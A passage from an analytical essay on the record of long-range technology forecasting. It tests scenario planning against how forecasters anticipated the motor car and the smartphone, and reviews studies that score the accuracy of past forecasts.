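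Much of what Wells inferred from this came true. He expected lorries and large haulage companies to run them. Motor buses would compete with suburban railways. Hired or private motor carriages would cover 300 miles or more in a day and let passengers stop wherever they liked. These vehicles would need wide new roads, probably of asphalt, with separate carriageways for each direction and bridges at the junctions. Horses would disappear from city streets. Railways would survive by specialising, for instance in coal and timber, and he expected almost all existing lines to still be in use a hundred years later.

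His second chapter is about where people would live. He assumed that hardly anyone would spend more than an hour travelling to work, so the radius of a city in miles could be no greater than the speed of its transport in miles per hour. People on foot can manage about four miles, and horses can extend that to about eight. A suburban service at 30 miles an hour would allow a radius of 30 miles. Since the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, the effect on land is much greater than the effect on speed:

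- on foot: π × 4² ≈ 50 square miles
- with horses: π × 8² ≈ 200 square miles
- at 30 miles an hour: π × 30² ≈ 2,800 square miles

He thought better-off commuters would have a radius of over 100 miles, which covers more than 31,000 square miles. Even forty million people would be thinly spread over that area, at about 1,300 per square mile, compared with 80,000 per square mile when four million live in fifty square miles.

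Wells then compared people's reasons for moving out with their reasons for staying. He thought gardens, healthier children and the wish for a house of one's own would draw prosperous families outwards, while shops, schools, doctors, theatres and the pleasure of crowds would hold them back. But better deliveries would make it less important to live near shops, and schools and doctors would follow their customers. The telephone would let many businessmen work from home. He predicted that most of Britain south of the Highlands would merge into one "urban region" of scattered houses, linked by new roads with restaurants and repair shops beside them.

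Wells had earlier expected London's population to multiply by seven in the next hundred years, as it had in the last hundred, and had imagined vast tenements along roofed streets. He now dismissed this as a "rule-of-three sum" and looked instead at why cities had grown. Long-distance railways had brought more trade to the centre, while most workers still had to live within walking distance of it. He reasoned that faster local transport would remove that restriction and ease the crowding. Critics of scenario planning tend to equate reasoning from present trends with extending them, but Wells used present trends to predict that one of them, crowding, would reverse.

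The same method also led him to wrong predictions. He expected moving platforms to carry people around city centres, and worked out that seven parallel strips, each four miles an hour faster than the last, would bring a passenger up to 28 miles an hour. He accepted that people would fly but thought flying would probably never seriously change transport, partly because it would make them sick and giddy. He suggested that America and Germany might have thousands of miles of motor roads by 1910, about a quarter of a century before Germany built its motorway network. He also thought it fairly safe to assume that London, St Petersburg and Berlin would each grow to well over twenty million people. In 2000 Berlin and the surrounding state of Brandenburg together had about six million.

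### Horses and the manure story

People who doubted that cars would replace horses had better reasons than it now seems. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, points out that both supporters and opponents of the railway had expected it to replace horses, but the number of horses grew. Railways carried more goods and passengers than anyone had before, all of which had to get to the station, and the railway companies used horses to move carriages around their yards. By Odlyzko's account, Britain's horse population did not peak until 1905.

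A planner who in 1895 expected more horses would have been right for ten years. The 1899 article seems to reflect the same uncertainty, stating both that the horse could not possibly disappear and that it would no longer be the chief bearer of burdens. Planners could infer from past experience that a new form of transport would create more work for the old one, but not that a machine able to make the whole journey, including the first and last mile, would be different.

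The best-known story about this period has no such evidence behind it. In 1894, a writer in *The Times* of London supposedly calculated that every street in the city would be under nine feet of horse manure within 50 years. Four years later, an international planning conference in New York is said to have ended early because nobody could solve the problem. The story appeals to people who want to show the folly of extrapolation, because the car soon made the calculation irrelevant.

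Nobody has found the 1894 *Times* article that supposedly predicted a horse manure crisis. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on a personal website, traces the story to an essay that the historian Stephen Davies published in 2004 without a precise reference. A planning meeting apparently took place in 1898, but no minutes have been found to show that it ended in despair. According to the Wikipedia article *Great horse manure crisis of 1894*, *The Times* rejected the attribution in 2018. The newspaper had printed a complaint about dust and mud on 8 June 1894, but it did not predict a crisis.

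Manure was a real nuisance. An 1893 book on London's horses included a complaint that stables, which used to sell their manure, now had to get rid of it. But the surviving evidence of what people expected goes against the legend. In January 1896 the Milan newspaper *Corriere della Sera* predicted that the spread of cars would remove manure from the streets.

### Device, spread and consequences

In 1892 Foster could already predict a horseless carriage from the falling price of electricity. By 1899 nobody needed to foresee the car, because newspaper readers could learn that it existed, what it cost and who was racing it. The members of the hypothetical tramway committee of 1895 would have seen little of it on the streets, but they could have read enough about it to put it on their list.

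Whether anyone foresaw the spread of the car is more disputed. The Foresight Institute's *Where is my flying car?* quotes the historian D. S. L. Cardwell, who wrote that "no one foresaw the universal motor car". The 1899 article and Watkins's list both contradict him. The Foresight essay applies his claim to Wells, and argues that Wells imagined private cars only for people who could afford chauffeurs. The first chapter of *Anticipations* gives this some support, since its traveller can sleep on the way and tell the carriage to wait. But in the second chapter Wells includes motor cars with bicycles, cameras and phonographs in the equipment of the future home, and expects them to provide work for a growing class of repairers. He probably imagined cars as common among the prosperous but not universal.

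The Foresight essay's explanation is that assembly lines made cars cheap enough for ordinary people, which nobody in the nineteenth century would have expected. This fits what the forecasts left out, since Watkins predicted the fall in price without giving a cause and the 1899 article did not address the problem. A planner who took these predictions seriously would still have had no way to judge whether mass ownership was ten years away or eighty.

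Wells did best at predicting consequences, which ought to be the hardest part. He succeeded because his argument about suburbs depended on speed and cost, and only loosely on the car. Fast electric trains would have led to much the same result. The 1899 author's prediction of quiet streets depended on a particular motor, and it failed when a different one prevailed. But in his two chapters on transport and cities, Wells does not discuss road deaths or the possibility that cars would clog the streets as badly as horses had.

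Hindsight makes these successes look more useful than they were. Someone reading widely in 1900 would also have found predictions of private airships, moving pavements and goods sent through pneumatic tubes, with no reliable way to tell which to believe. That is a serious problem for a forecaster but less so for a scenario team, which could have made motor cars common in one scenario and improved the trams in another.

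Premise 2 is therefore false of the motor car from about 1899 if "what planners know" means the possibilities they could have read about. The essays of 1892 suggest that the premise is closer to the truth if the phrase means what most informed people took seriously. The premise is true if the phrase means knowing how soon and how cheaply the car would spread.

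## What forecasters and scenario writers foresaw of the smartphone

The smartphone is a fairer test of scenario planning than the motor car, because companies and governments were already using scenarios while engineers were developing the smartphone's parts. In 2000 a planner could have bought some version of most of the components of the 2007 iPhone, but nothing like the iPhone itself. The smartphone was therefore an uncombined technology for much of the period. It supports Premise 2, that transformative technologies lie outside what planners know, only if nobody had thought of putting the parts together.

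### When the parts became available

The mobile phone was itself a combination, and it began with an idea for sharing radio channels. American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025) traces the idea to a memo that Donald Ring wrote in December 1947 at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. Car telephones at the time relied on one powerful transmitter per city, so each conversation took up a channel for dozens of miles around. Most systems could serve no more than 250 subscribers. Ring proposed dividing a city into small cells, each with its own weak transmitter. Neighbouring cells would use different frequencies, but cells further apart could reuse the same ones.

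Nobody could build such a network in 1947. When a caller drove from one cell to the next, the network had to switch the call to a new transmitter and frequency without interrupting it, and only fast computers could do this for thousands of callers. A phone small enough to carry also depended on the cells, because with a receiver nearby it could transmit at less than one watt instead of as much as 30. Engineers developed the integrated circuit in 1958, and Intel began selling microprocessors in 1971. Motorola demonstrated a hand-held phone weighing almost two pounds in 1973, and AT&T tested a network of ten cells near Chicago in 1978. Commercial service began in October 1983.

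American Heritage observes that for most of this time mobile telephony adopted advances from the rest of electronics and led to few new ones. A planner who followed only the telephone industry would therefore have overlooked the fields where most of those advances were made.

By 1995 most of the other parts existed. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, the web opened to the public that same year, and GPS became fully operational in 1995. IBM had already combined some of the parts in the Simon, a touch-screen mobile phone that went on sale in 1994 and could send email.

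A fast, cheap connection was still missing. Around 2000, operators began adding packet data to their digital networks. Packet data divides messages into small units so that many users can share a channel without holding a line open. The next generation of networks, known as 3G, was supposed to bring colour video and fast internet access to handsets, but it arrived slowly. According to WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, AT&T's former wireless division cut its planned 3G launch from 13 American cities to four in December 2002 and postponed it to the end of 2004. By 2005 all the main parts were on sale.

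Futures researchers call a break a "hidden discontinuity" when it results from several trends that each look unremarkable, or from one slow process. Suppose, for illustration, that people will buy a pocket computer only if its battery, screen, connection and price are all good enough for them. If each of the four satisfies half of potential buyers, independently of the others, then 0.5⁴, or about 6%, will buy one. If each improves until it satisfies 90%, the share rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the market grows more than tenfold even though none of the four figures has doubled.

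A scenario team that listed these trends separately would see four modest improvements. It could not multiply them together until someone had thought of a product that needed all four.

### Early descriptions of the device

Some designers had the idea of carrying a networked computer around long before the parts for a smartphone were ready, though their designs were not telephones. In 1972 Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described the Dynabook, a portable computer the size of a notebook on which children could read, write, draw and program. He expected networks to connect it to distant libraries. In the early 1990s Mark Weiser and his colleagues at the same centre built palm-sized computers that exchanged data with the building's network by infrared light.

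The idea of a pocket telephone for everyone is older still. FEE's *We Could Have Had Cell Phones 40 Years Earlier* (2017) describes a 1945 Saturday Evening Post article in which Jett, an official at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), predicted that millions of citizens would soon be using "handie-talkies". He expected the technology to be ready within months. The US government did not allocate frequencies for cellular radio until 1982, and FEE blames it for the delay. American Heritage agrees that the FCC was slow, but says that nobody offered cellular service in the 1940s or 1950s mainly because they lacked the computing power.

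American Heritage also claims that no one in 1946 regarded mobile telephony as a mass market, but Jett's forecast of the previous year contradicts this. When the FCC reviewed its frequencies around 1968, another commissioner, Robert E. Lee, worried that every family might one day believe its car had to have a phone, which he thought would be a frivolous use of the airwaves.

By the early 1990s, general readers could find such predictions in print. In 1992, the Christian Science Monitor's *1900s End as They Began* described a portable phone that would work anywhere in the country, with a network that would find a traveller in another city and divert unwanted calls to a pager. Elon University's collection of early internet predictions quotes a 1994 book by Bill Eager on using wireless networks for data as well as calls. Eager wrote that wireless communication "makes information portable" and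 that annual American revenue from wireless data could approach $10 billion by 2000.

### The AT&T estimate and other market forecasts

Market forecasters already knew about the mobile phone and had only to estimate how many people would use one. Their best-known failure is an estimate of 900,000 users by 2000. In the popular version of the story, the consulting firm McKinsey gave AT&T this figure in the early 1980s, and AT&T left the business as a result. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, an article in the newsletter So What?, tells this version and gives the figure as a worldwide total.

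Other accounts attribute the estimate to AT&T itself and apply it only to the United States. Sisodia, a business professor, wrote around 1994 that Bell Laboratories had made it about ten years earlier. *The Development of Cellular Phones* dates it to 1983. In WINLAB's account, the most specific, Craig McCaw, who owned a cable television company, found the figure in 1981 in a document that AT&T had filed with the FCC. Only the filing could settle the matter. AT&T probably made an estimate of about this size, but McKinsey's part in it is unverified.

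The claim that the estimate drove AT&T out of the business is also doubtful. When the government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly, the company gave its cellular operation to the regional telephone companies. One employee recalled in RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999) that she nearly cried at the news. A low forecast may have made the loss easier for managers to accept, but the break-up alone is enough to explain AT&T's exit. AT&T returned to the business in 1994 in an $11.5 billion merger with McCaw's company.

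Mehta and Musey (2015), in *Overestimating Wireless Demand*, describe how people come to trust a doubtful number. It is repeated without its original qualifications, and well-known organisations make it seem more credible by using it. One of their examples is the claim that piracy had led to the loss of 750,000 jobs in the United States, a figure that was originally the top of a broad range. People may have come to attribute the 900,000 estimate to McKinsey in a similar way.

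Motorola's forecast is better documented. In November 1980 the magazine Electronic Business printed the company's projection of 207,399 phones in ten major American markets in 2000. Time's *Shocker* compares this with the 109 million people who had wireless phones nationwide that year, and acknowledges that the projection might refer to sales or to subscribers. The comparison also exaggerates Motorola's error because the projection covered only ten markets. But if those markets had only a fifth of the country's users, they had about 22 million, more than 100 times the projection.

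Motorola knew about the hand-held phone, having demonstrated one seven years earlier. Time magazine suggests that the company did not foresee how far mass production would lower prices, or how much competition would follow the break-up of AT&T. Martin Cooper, who had led the work on the prototype, later told RCR Wireless that people had laughed at him for expecting portable phones to outnumber car phones within five years of the commercial launch.

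Forecasts became more accurate as the industry grew. In 1993, analysts expected 25 million American subscribers by 1997 (RCR Wireless), but there were already 32.1 million in 1995 (Dataquest, 1996). Also in 1995, the consulting firm EMCI predicted 80 million users by 2000 (RCR Wireless, *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts*). Its forecast was about 27% too low, whereas the AT&T estimate had been too low by a factor of about 120.

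AT&T had found signs of a much larger market by 1991. It surveyed more than 1,000 screened household and business users about a very small phone that people could use almost anywhere. It estimated that more than half of American households would be interested in some such service, assuming it had been widely available for ten years. The survey suggests that forecasters could learn something about demand by describing a phone that did not yet exist in that form, although people may express interest in a service without being willing to pay a monthly bill for it.

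Some forecasts of mobile technology were too high. In 2001 the investment bank Unterberg Towbin projected 600 million users of wireless data within five years, up from about 30 million in 2000, according to *#TBT*, RCR Wireless' look back at old news. Mehta and Musey's figures imply that there were a little over 460 million mobile broadband subscriptions worldwide in 2008. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second leaves out people who used slower data services. Mehta and Musey also found that several prominent forecasts of demand for mobile data exceeded the actual traffic.

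An inaccurate forecast could still be enough to act on. McCaw saw an opportunity in AT&T's estimate and began applying for cellular licences, which then cost about $4.50 per inhabitant of the area they covered. In 1989 his company bought a competitor for the equivalent of $350 per inhabitant.

### Global Trends 2015

For *Global Trends 2015* (2000), the National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, consulted outside experts and identified seven driving forces, including science and technology. The main text projects these forces to 2015. An appendix presents four scenarios that several dozen specialists developed in workshops in the autumn of 1999.

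The main text covers mobile internet access, describing the prospect of "universal wireless connectivity via hand-held devices" and large numbers of cheap, low-altitude satellites. This is a recognisable description of what a smartphone does, published more than six years before the iPhone went on sale. It does not mention a touch screen or specify whether the device is a telephone or a small computer, but a planner could have used it to ask what would happen if people carried the internet with them.

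The Council was also roughly right about scale. It expected information technology to spread rapidly as equipment became cheaper, and to make "major inroads" in both rural and urban areas around the world by 2015. Mehta and Musey cite an estimate of 2.3 billion mobile broadband subscriptions at the end of 2014, or about one for every three of the 7.2 billion people the Council expected in 2015. Those inroads were certainly major, although so loose a phrase would have been hard to prove wrong. The Council was mistaken about satellites, since networks on the ground carried most of this traffic, and a reader in 2000 could not have known which part of the forecast to trust.

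The National Intelligence Council had one notable success in foreseeing consequences. It suggested that the "sudden rise of a Web-connected opposition" might change the course of individual countries in the Middle East. In the uprisings of 2010 and 2011, protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used social media to spread news and organise. But the Council also thought that the Chinese government would probably be much less able to control information by 2015. The government went on to build an extensive system of online censorship.

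The pages on information technology discuss privacy and fears of "cultural contamination" but do not mention app markets or the use of social networks on phones. The Council warned that people would not be fully aware of the wider effects of new technologies as they emerged. The warning was reasonable, but it gave planners no particular effect to prepare for.

The four scenarios treat technology much more generally:

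- In "Inclusive Globalization", conditions favour the rapid spread of information technology, biotechnology and new materials.
- In "Pernicious Globalization", innovation is slow, a few rich countries get most of the benefit, and information technology helps terrorists and criminals.
- In "Regional Competition", technology advances quickly, but trade barriers between regions hold it back.
- In "Post-Polar World", countries compete for access to advanced technology, and Asian demand for military technology grows.

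None of the scenarios mentions hand-held devices or mobile phones. They differ in how fast technology spreads and who benefits, so a telephone company or a newspaper could not have used them to compare a future in which most people carried a device connected to the internet with one in which few did. The students planning for health education in Africa listed cheap wireless but did not build a scenario around it either.

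The Council also listed eight possibilities that differed from its main projections, among them a new epidemic on the scale of HIV/AIDS and the collapse of the alliance between the United States and Europe. None of the eight was a new technology, though the Council predicted "quantum leaps" in information technology in its main text. It expected innovation to come from combining existing fields and putting old technologies to new uses, but its examples were scientific disciplines and computer chips.

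The omission may have been sensible, because the Council wrote for national security officials, who cared more about wars and failing states than about what people did with their phones. It discussed an opposition that organised online because such an opposition could affect the stability of governments. But a scenario in which such movements appeared in several countries at once could have helped a diplomat planning for the Middle East.

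### How far premise 2 holds for the smartphone

One set of scenarios cannot show how often scenario teams anticipated the smartphone. Shell's global scenarios, or Randall's four 1997 scenarios for consumers and the internet, may have done better or worse. A team working for a telephone company would have had more reason than an intelligence body to build a scenario around a pocket device. But this one example disproves the claim that the mobile internet was still outside every planner's knowledge in 2000, because the Council's experts included it in their report and it was missing only from the scenarios.

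Premise 2 is stronger as a claim about how widely a technology will spread, especially in its early years. AT&T and Motorola knew more about mobile phones than almost anyone, yet they underestimated the number of users by a factor of about 100. By 1995, EMCI's error was small enough that a company could have planned around it. How well the premise holds therefore depends on how long before mass adoption the planners were working. A scenario team in 1981 could have reduced the damage from this error by including a future in which mobile phones were as common as landlines.

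A technology's consequences are the hardest part to foresee. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Odlyzko considers human behaviour the main difficulty, because people often use a technology in ways its inventors did not have in mind. An app market makes forecasting harder still, because nobody in 2000 could have listed the programs that thousands of developers would later write.

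Planners could still have foreseen some consequences by reasoning as H. G. Wells had about transport. In 1999 the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, observed that mobile users now called a person rather than a place. From that change alone, a planner could have inferred that people would arrange meetings at shorter notice and that public telephones would lose their customers.

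## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

The motor car and the smartphone are only two examples, which critics chose to make a point. Several researchers have more systematically checked dozens or hundreds of old forecasts against what happened. The overall accuracy they report for forecasts more than ten years ahead ranges from 14% to 76%, partly because they defined a correct forecast differently. Nearly all of them measured how many predictions came true, but Premise 2, that transformative technologies lie outside what planners know, depends on how many of the important technologies anyone had predicted.

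### Hit rate and coverage

The hit rate is the share of listed predictions that came true. Coverage is the share of the technologies that turned out to matter that the forecasters had predicted:

- hit rate = predictions that came true ÷ all predictions made
- coverage = important technologies predicted ÷ all important technologies

In an invented example, two panels in 1970 predict the technologies of 2000, and a historian later lists the 20 technologies that mattered most in those thirty years.

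| | Cautious panel | Bold panel |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions made | 10 | 100 |
| Predictions that came true | 8 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 30% |
| Predicted, out of the historian's 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Coverage | 20% | 75% |

The cautious panel would be more useful to a company that could fund only ten projects. But nobody expects every scenario to come true, so a scenario team worried about leaving out something decisive would do better with the bold panel, even though 70 of its predictions were wrong.

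A high hit rate therefore does not refute premise 2, nor does a low one support it. Hit rates still matter to scenario planners because they indicate how many false candidates a team must consider for each real one. The bold panel's list contains more than two failures for every success, and a team with four storylines cannot include every candidate.

### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Inviting more specialists would therefore not necessarily have improved a scenario team's predictions, although they might have mentioned technologies that nobody else on the team knew about.

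In the collection of predictions, Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between people who predicted change and people who expected things to stay as they were. This doesn't support what critics of scenario planning usually assume, that forecasters err by expecting too little change.

Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This fits the earlier point that the effects of a general-purpose technology depend on what its users later invent. H. G. Wells may have been an exception, since he predicted the effects of faster transport well. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports Paul Crabtree's assessment that about 80% of the predictions in his *Anticipations* were at least partly right, which is a generous standard.

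### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* included a surprise-free projection and a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright had a panel score the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Muehlhauser describes the scoring procedure and considers what the result means in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). He was working for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that wanted to know how far ahead it could sensibly plan.

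Albright's eight judges came from a range of scientific fields in industry and universities. Each rated every forecast independently on a five-point scale:

1. a remarkable prediction that has come true
2. a good prediction that has come true
3. a prediction that has not come true yet but might
4. a wrong prediction
5. a prediction so wrong that the judge wonders what the forecasters were thinking

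Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This could be a strict test, because a forecast rated 2 by seven judges and 3 by the eighth would average 2.125 and fail.

About 45% of the forecasts passed. The four highest-rated were cheap, high-capacity worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and many practical uses for lasers. The four lowest-rated were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for uses such as mining, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based defences against ballistic missiles.

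Albright divided the list into nine fields. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when these technologies were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. As their cost fell, more people could afford to experiment with them, which helped sustain the trends.

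Kahn and Wiener did best in computing, one of the clearest examples of a general-purpose technology, which counts against the critics' view. They apparently succeeded by extending known trends, which critics regard as the weakness of scenario planning. But businesses had been buying computers for more than a decade by 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had to foresee only in general terms how far a known machine would spread. A planner who read "pervasive business use of computers" would have known to expect computers in every office, but not in homes or pockets.

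### How many innovations Kahn and Wiener expected

A score of 45% is respectable if the forecasters considered each prediction a long shot, but poor if they were almost certain. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" that it would arrive before 2000, and that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of these estimates.

Muehlhauser considers two interpretations of this remark. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90–95 of the 100 innovations to arrive, or they may have meant that 90–95 of them each had a "great likelihood" of arriving, something like 65–90%. He finds the first interpretation hard to believe because the list is so radical and specific. Kahn and Wiener also disclaim any attempt to "predict" particular aspects of the future, although Muehlhauser thinks that hundreds of statements in their book read most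 naturally as predictions.

He nevertheless leans towards the first interpretation because of a second list in the book. Kahn and Wiener named 25 "less likely" innovations and described them as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every innovation on the main list of 100 was more likely than all 25 of these, then all 100 must have had probabilities above 83%.

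The argument depends on taking a loose phrase literally, and it still falls short of 90–95%, because a hundred forecasts at just over 83% each should produce about 83 successes. But the charge of overconfidence holds at lower figures too. Even if Kahn and Wiener agreed with only 90 of the estimates and took "great likelihood" to mean 65%, they should have expected about 59 successes from those 90 alone (90 × 0.65 = 58.5), and Albright's panel found about 45 in the whole list. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a review of experiments in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions were right 70–80% of the time.

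### Military forecasts since 1945

Armed forces have a strong reason to look far ahead, since a major weapon can take twenty years to develop. *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn, 1988), an official history, describes five large technology forecasts for the US Air Force and its predecessor: *Toward New Horizons* (1945), the Woods Hole Summer Studies (1957–58), *Project Forecast* (1964), *New Horizons II* (1975) and *Project Forecast II* (1986). Each was meant to identify scientific trends over the next one to three decades and relate them to weapons the Air Force might want.

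The aeronautics expert Theodore von Kármán directed the first study. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, asked him to search the world for the most advanced aeronautical ideas from wartime research and project them into the future. Von Kármán chose 33 academic colleagues, mainly from Caltech and MIT. After a year of study in the United States, Europe and Asia, they produced fourteen volumes. Von Kármán preferred outsiders because he wanted disinterested advice, but independent scientists had a smaller role in each later study as military scientists and engineers replaced them. The reports also shifted from basic science toward technology.

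This history suggests a problem with judging such forecasts by their hit rate, because the forecasters were advising the organisation that would decide which research to fund. *Project Forecast II*, for example, was supposed to give the Air Force's laboratories new lines of research. If the laboratories then develop what the forecasters recommended, the forecast comes true partly because it was made. The trend Gorn describes may also have narrowed the range of technologies the forecasts covered, because people who work on an organisation's existing programmes are probably less likely to suggest a technology from outside them.

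In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored a different set of military forecasts and reached the most favourable result in this literature. The two scientists, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, looked for works from 1990 to 2000 that described the military technology of 2020. They kept five with enough technical detail: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army project, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer, Ralph Peters. They extracted 81 statements about land warfare from these works, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided".

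Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements in their own fields, with at least four judges for each. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, a complete system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Judges could also give partial credit. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing assessment, giving extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

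The 81 statements scored 0.76 on average. By a looser measure, 66 (81%) were at least half true, and by a still looser one, 72 (89%) pointed to a line of research that had made significant progress and was still active. As in Albright's study, statements about information technology were the most accurate. Those about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Kott and Perconti (2025) presented the overall result to NATO as "76% or better" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*

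This number is hard to apply to scenario planning, partly because Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' qualifications. If a forecaster had written that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they scored the statement that it would be available. Some of the forecasts they counted as failures may therefore have described only possibilities.

Some forecasts contradict each other. Peters and another author predicted a high-power laser on a combat aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. At least one of these forecasts had to lower the average accuracy, but a scenario team could have used both.

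Kott and Perconti measured only whether a predicted device existed, not whether armies adopted it or how it affected warfare. They acknowledge that they did not count new technologies that none of their sources had predicted, and they consider this a more serious limitation than any problem with the judging. Their three percentages would therefore be the same even if all five sources had missed the most important weapon of the period.

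### Whether and when

Kott and Perconti's 76% looks incompatible with the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013). According to Kott and Perconti's summary, that paper found that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more.

Most of the gap may come from how the two teams treated dates. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 about 2010 has a 20-year horizon, so the event had to occur between 2004 and 2016. If the technology arrived in 2002, the forecast would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's, which accepted any arrival before the deadline. Early arrivals are not rare, since Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated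 the wait as often as they underestimated it.

Fye and colleagues examined nine characteristics of the forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall. But expert forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that eventually happened, which suggests that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are better at predicting when.

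Whether a technology will arrive usually matters more to a scenario team than when. A team working in 1990 could have used an expert's list of plausible technologies without trusting the dates, which it could have varied between scenarios. The dates would matter more to a company deciding when to build a factory. In *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007), Youtie, Shapira and colleagues found errors in both directions among forecasts for American industry. Technologies for integrating factory systems fell short of expectations in the 1980s, while in the 1990s manufacturers adopted the internet much faster than forecasters had expected.

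### Why the scores are hard to interpret

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined the record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that very little can be learned from it. He also commissioned a new study from the team behind Fye's paper, but found its results hard to learn from too.

Vague wording is one reason the accuracy of long-range forecasts is hard to judge. A 1977 forecast that the average American car would get 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is precise enough to check, but a 1964 forecast that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 is not. The 1964 forecast could describe the internet, but Muehlhauser points out that "wide access" might mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and each would give a different date. An evaluator could therefore count the forecast as a success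 or dismiss it, depending on whether they wanted to show that forecasters anticipated the internet.

Researchers usually discard statements that they cannot check, so the published scores describe only the clearer forecasts. For example, in a 2012 study that Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, prepared for the US Defense Department, her team found 2,279 forecasts in 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific and complete enough to assess, and verified 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Discarding vague statements is a mistake when measuring coverage, because a scenario team could have built a storyline on a statement too loose to score, such as "People will carry a device that connects them to all the world's information."

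Another reason is the lack of a baseline, meaning the score a simple method would have achieved on the same questions. A forecaster can get a perfect hit rate by predicting only the obvious. Nobody polled ordinary engineers in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, so we cannot tell whether they would have done better or worse than 45%.

A baseline is easier to find when the forecaster chooses between fixed answers. Kott and Perconti describe a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente of 18 possible developments in mental health care. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each development would do at least as well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something. But coin tossing is a low baseline, because an informed person could dismiss some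 developments at once. Technology forecasts are more open-ended, and Muehlhauser is not convinced by the random baselines that Fye's paper uses for them.

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of expert judgment avoids several of these problems because he asked for answers he could check and compare with chance. In a 2023 update, Muehlhauser notes that Tetlock and his co-authors have published more results from the study's long-range questions. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* covers predictions experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on topics where specialists had no short-range advantage.

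The nuclear result is the one closest to technology, and it differs from Wise's finding that specific expertise did not help. The two do not directly conflict, because Tetlock's specialists were predicting the spread of a weapon that had existed for more than forty years, while Wise's Americans were often predicting inventions. Neither study can show whether specialists are better at thinking of a technology that nobody has yet predicted, because Tetlock supplied the questions and Wise could score only written predictions.

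Selective memory also distorts the record. Magazines like to print famous mistakes. A typical collection in Time included Thomas Edison's view that alternating current was a waste of time and Franklin Roosevelt's prediction, as Assistant Secretary of the Navy, that aeroplanes would never be useful against a fleet. Few people mention the men who correctly predicted satellite television in 1967. Some successes do become famous. Journalists praised the accuracy of Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014, for example, but Kott and Perconti know of no systematic score for those predictions. Muehlhauser observes that writers who think long-range forecasting is possible and writers who think it is impossible both rely on lists of examples that suit them.

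The famous mistakes also do not support premise 2, because they concern technologies that people already knew about. Edison knew about alternating current when he dismissed it, and Roosevelt had heard of aeroplanes when he underestimated them. Collections of such quotations cannot show how often a technology appears that nobody had in mind, because nobody would have been quoted dismissing it.

### The 1937 report and what it left out

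To measure coverage, a researcher has to start from the technologies that mattered and look for them in earlier forecasts. *Technological Trends and National Policy*, which a US government committee published in 1937, is a natural place to look. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, the sociologist William Ogburn of the University of Chicago directed the 450,000-word report. Its purpose was close to that of scenario planning, since the committee wanted the government to prepare for the social effects of new inventions instead of discovering them too late, as it had with the motor car.

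The committee singled out 13 inventions that might soon be widely used and have important social effects. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) listed them:

- the mechanical cotton picker
- air-conditioning
- plastics
- the photoelectric cell
- artificial cotton and wool-like fibres made from cellulose
- synthetic rubber
- prefabricated houses
- television
- facsimile transmission, which sends pictures and text by wire or radio
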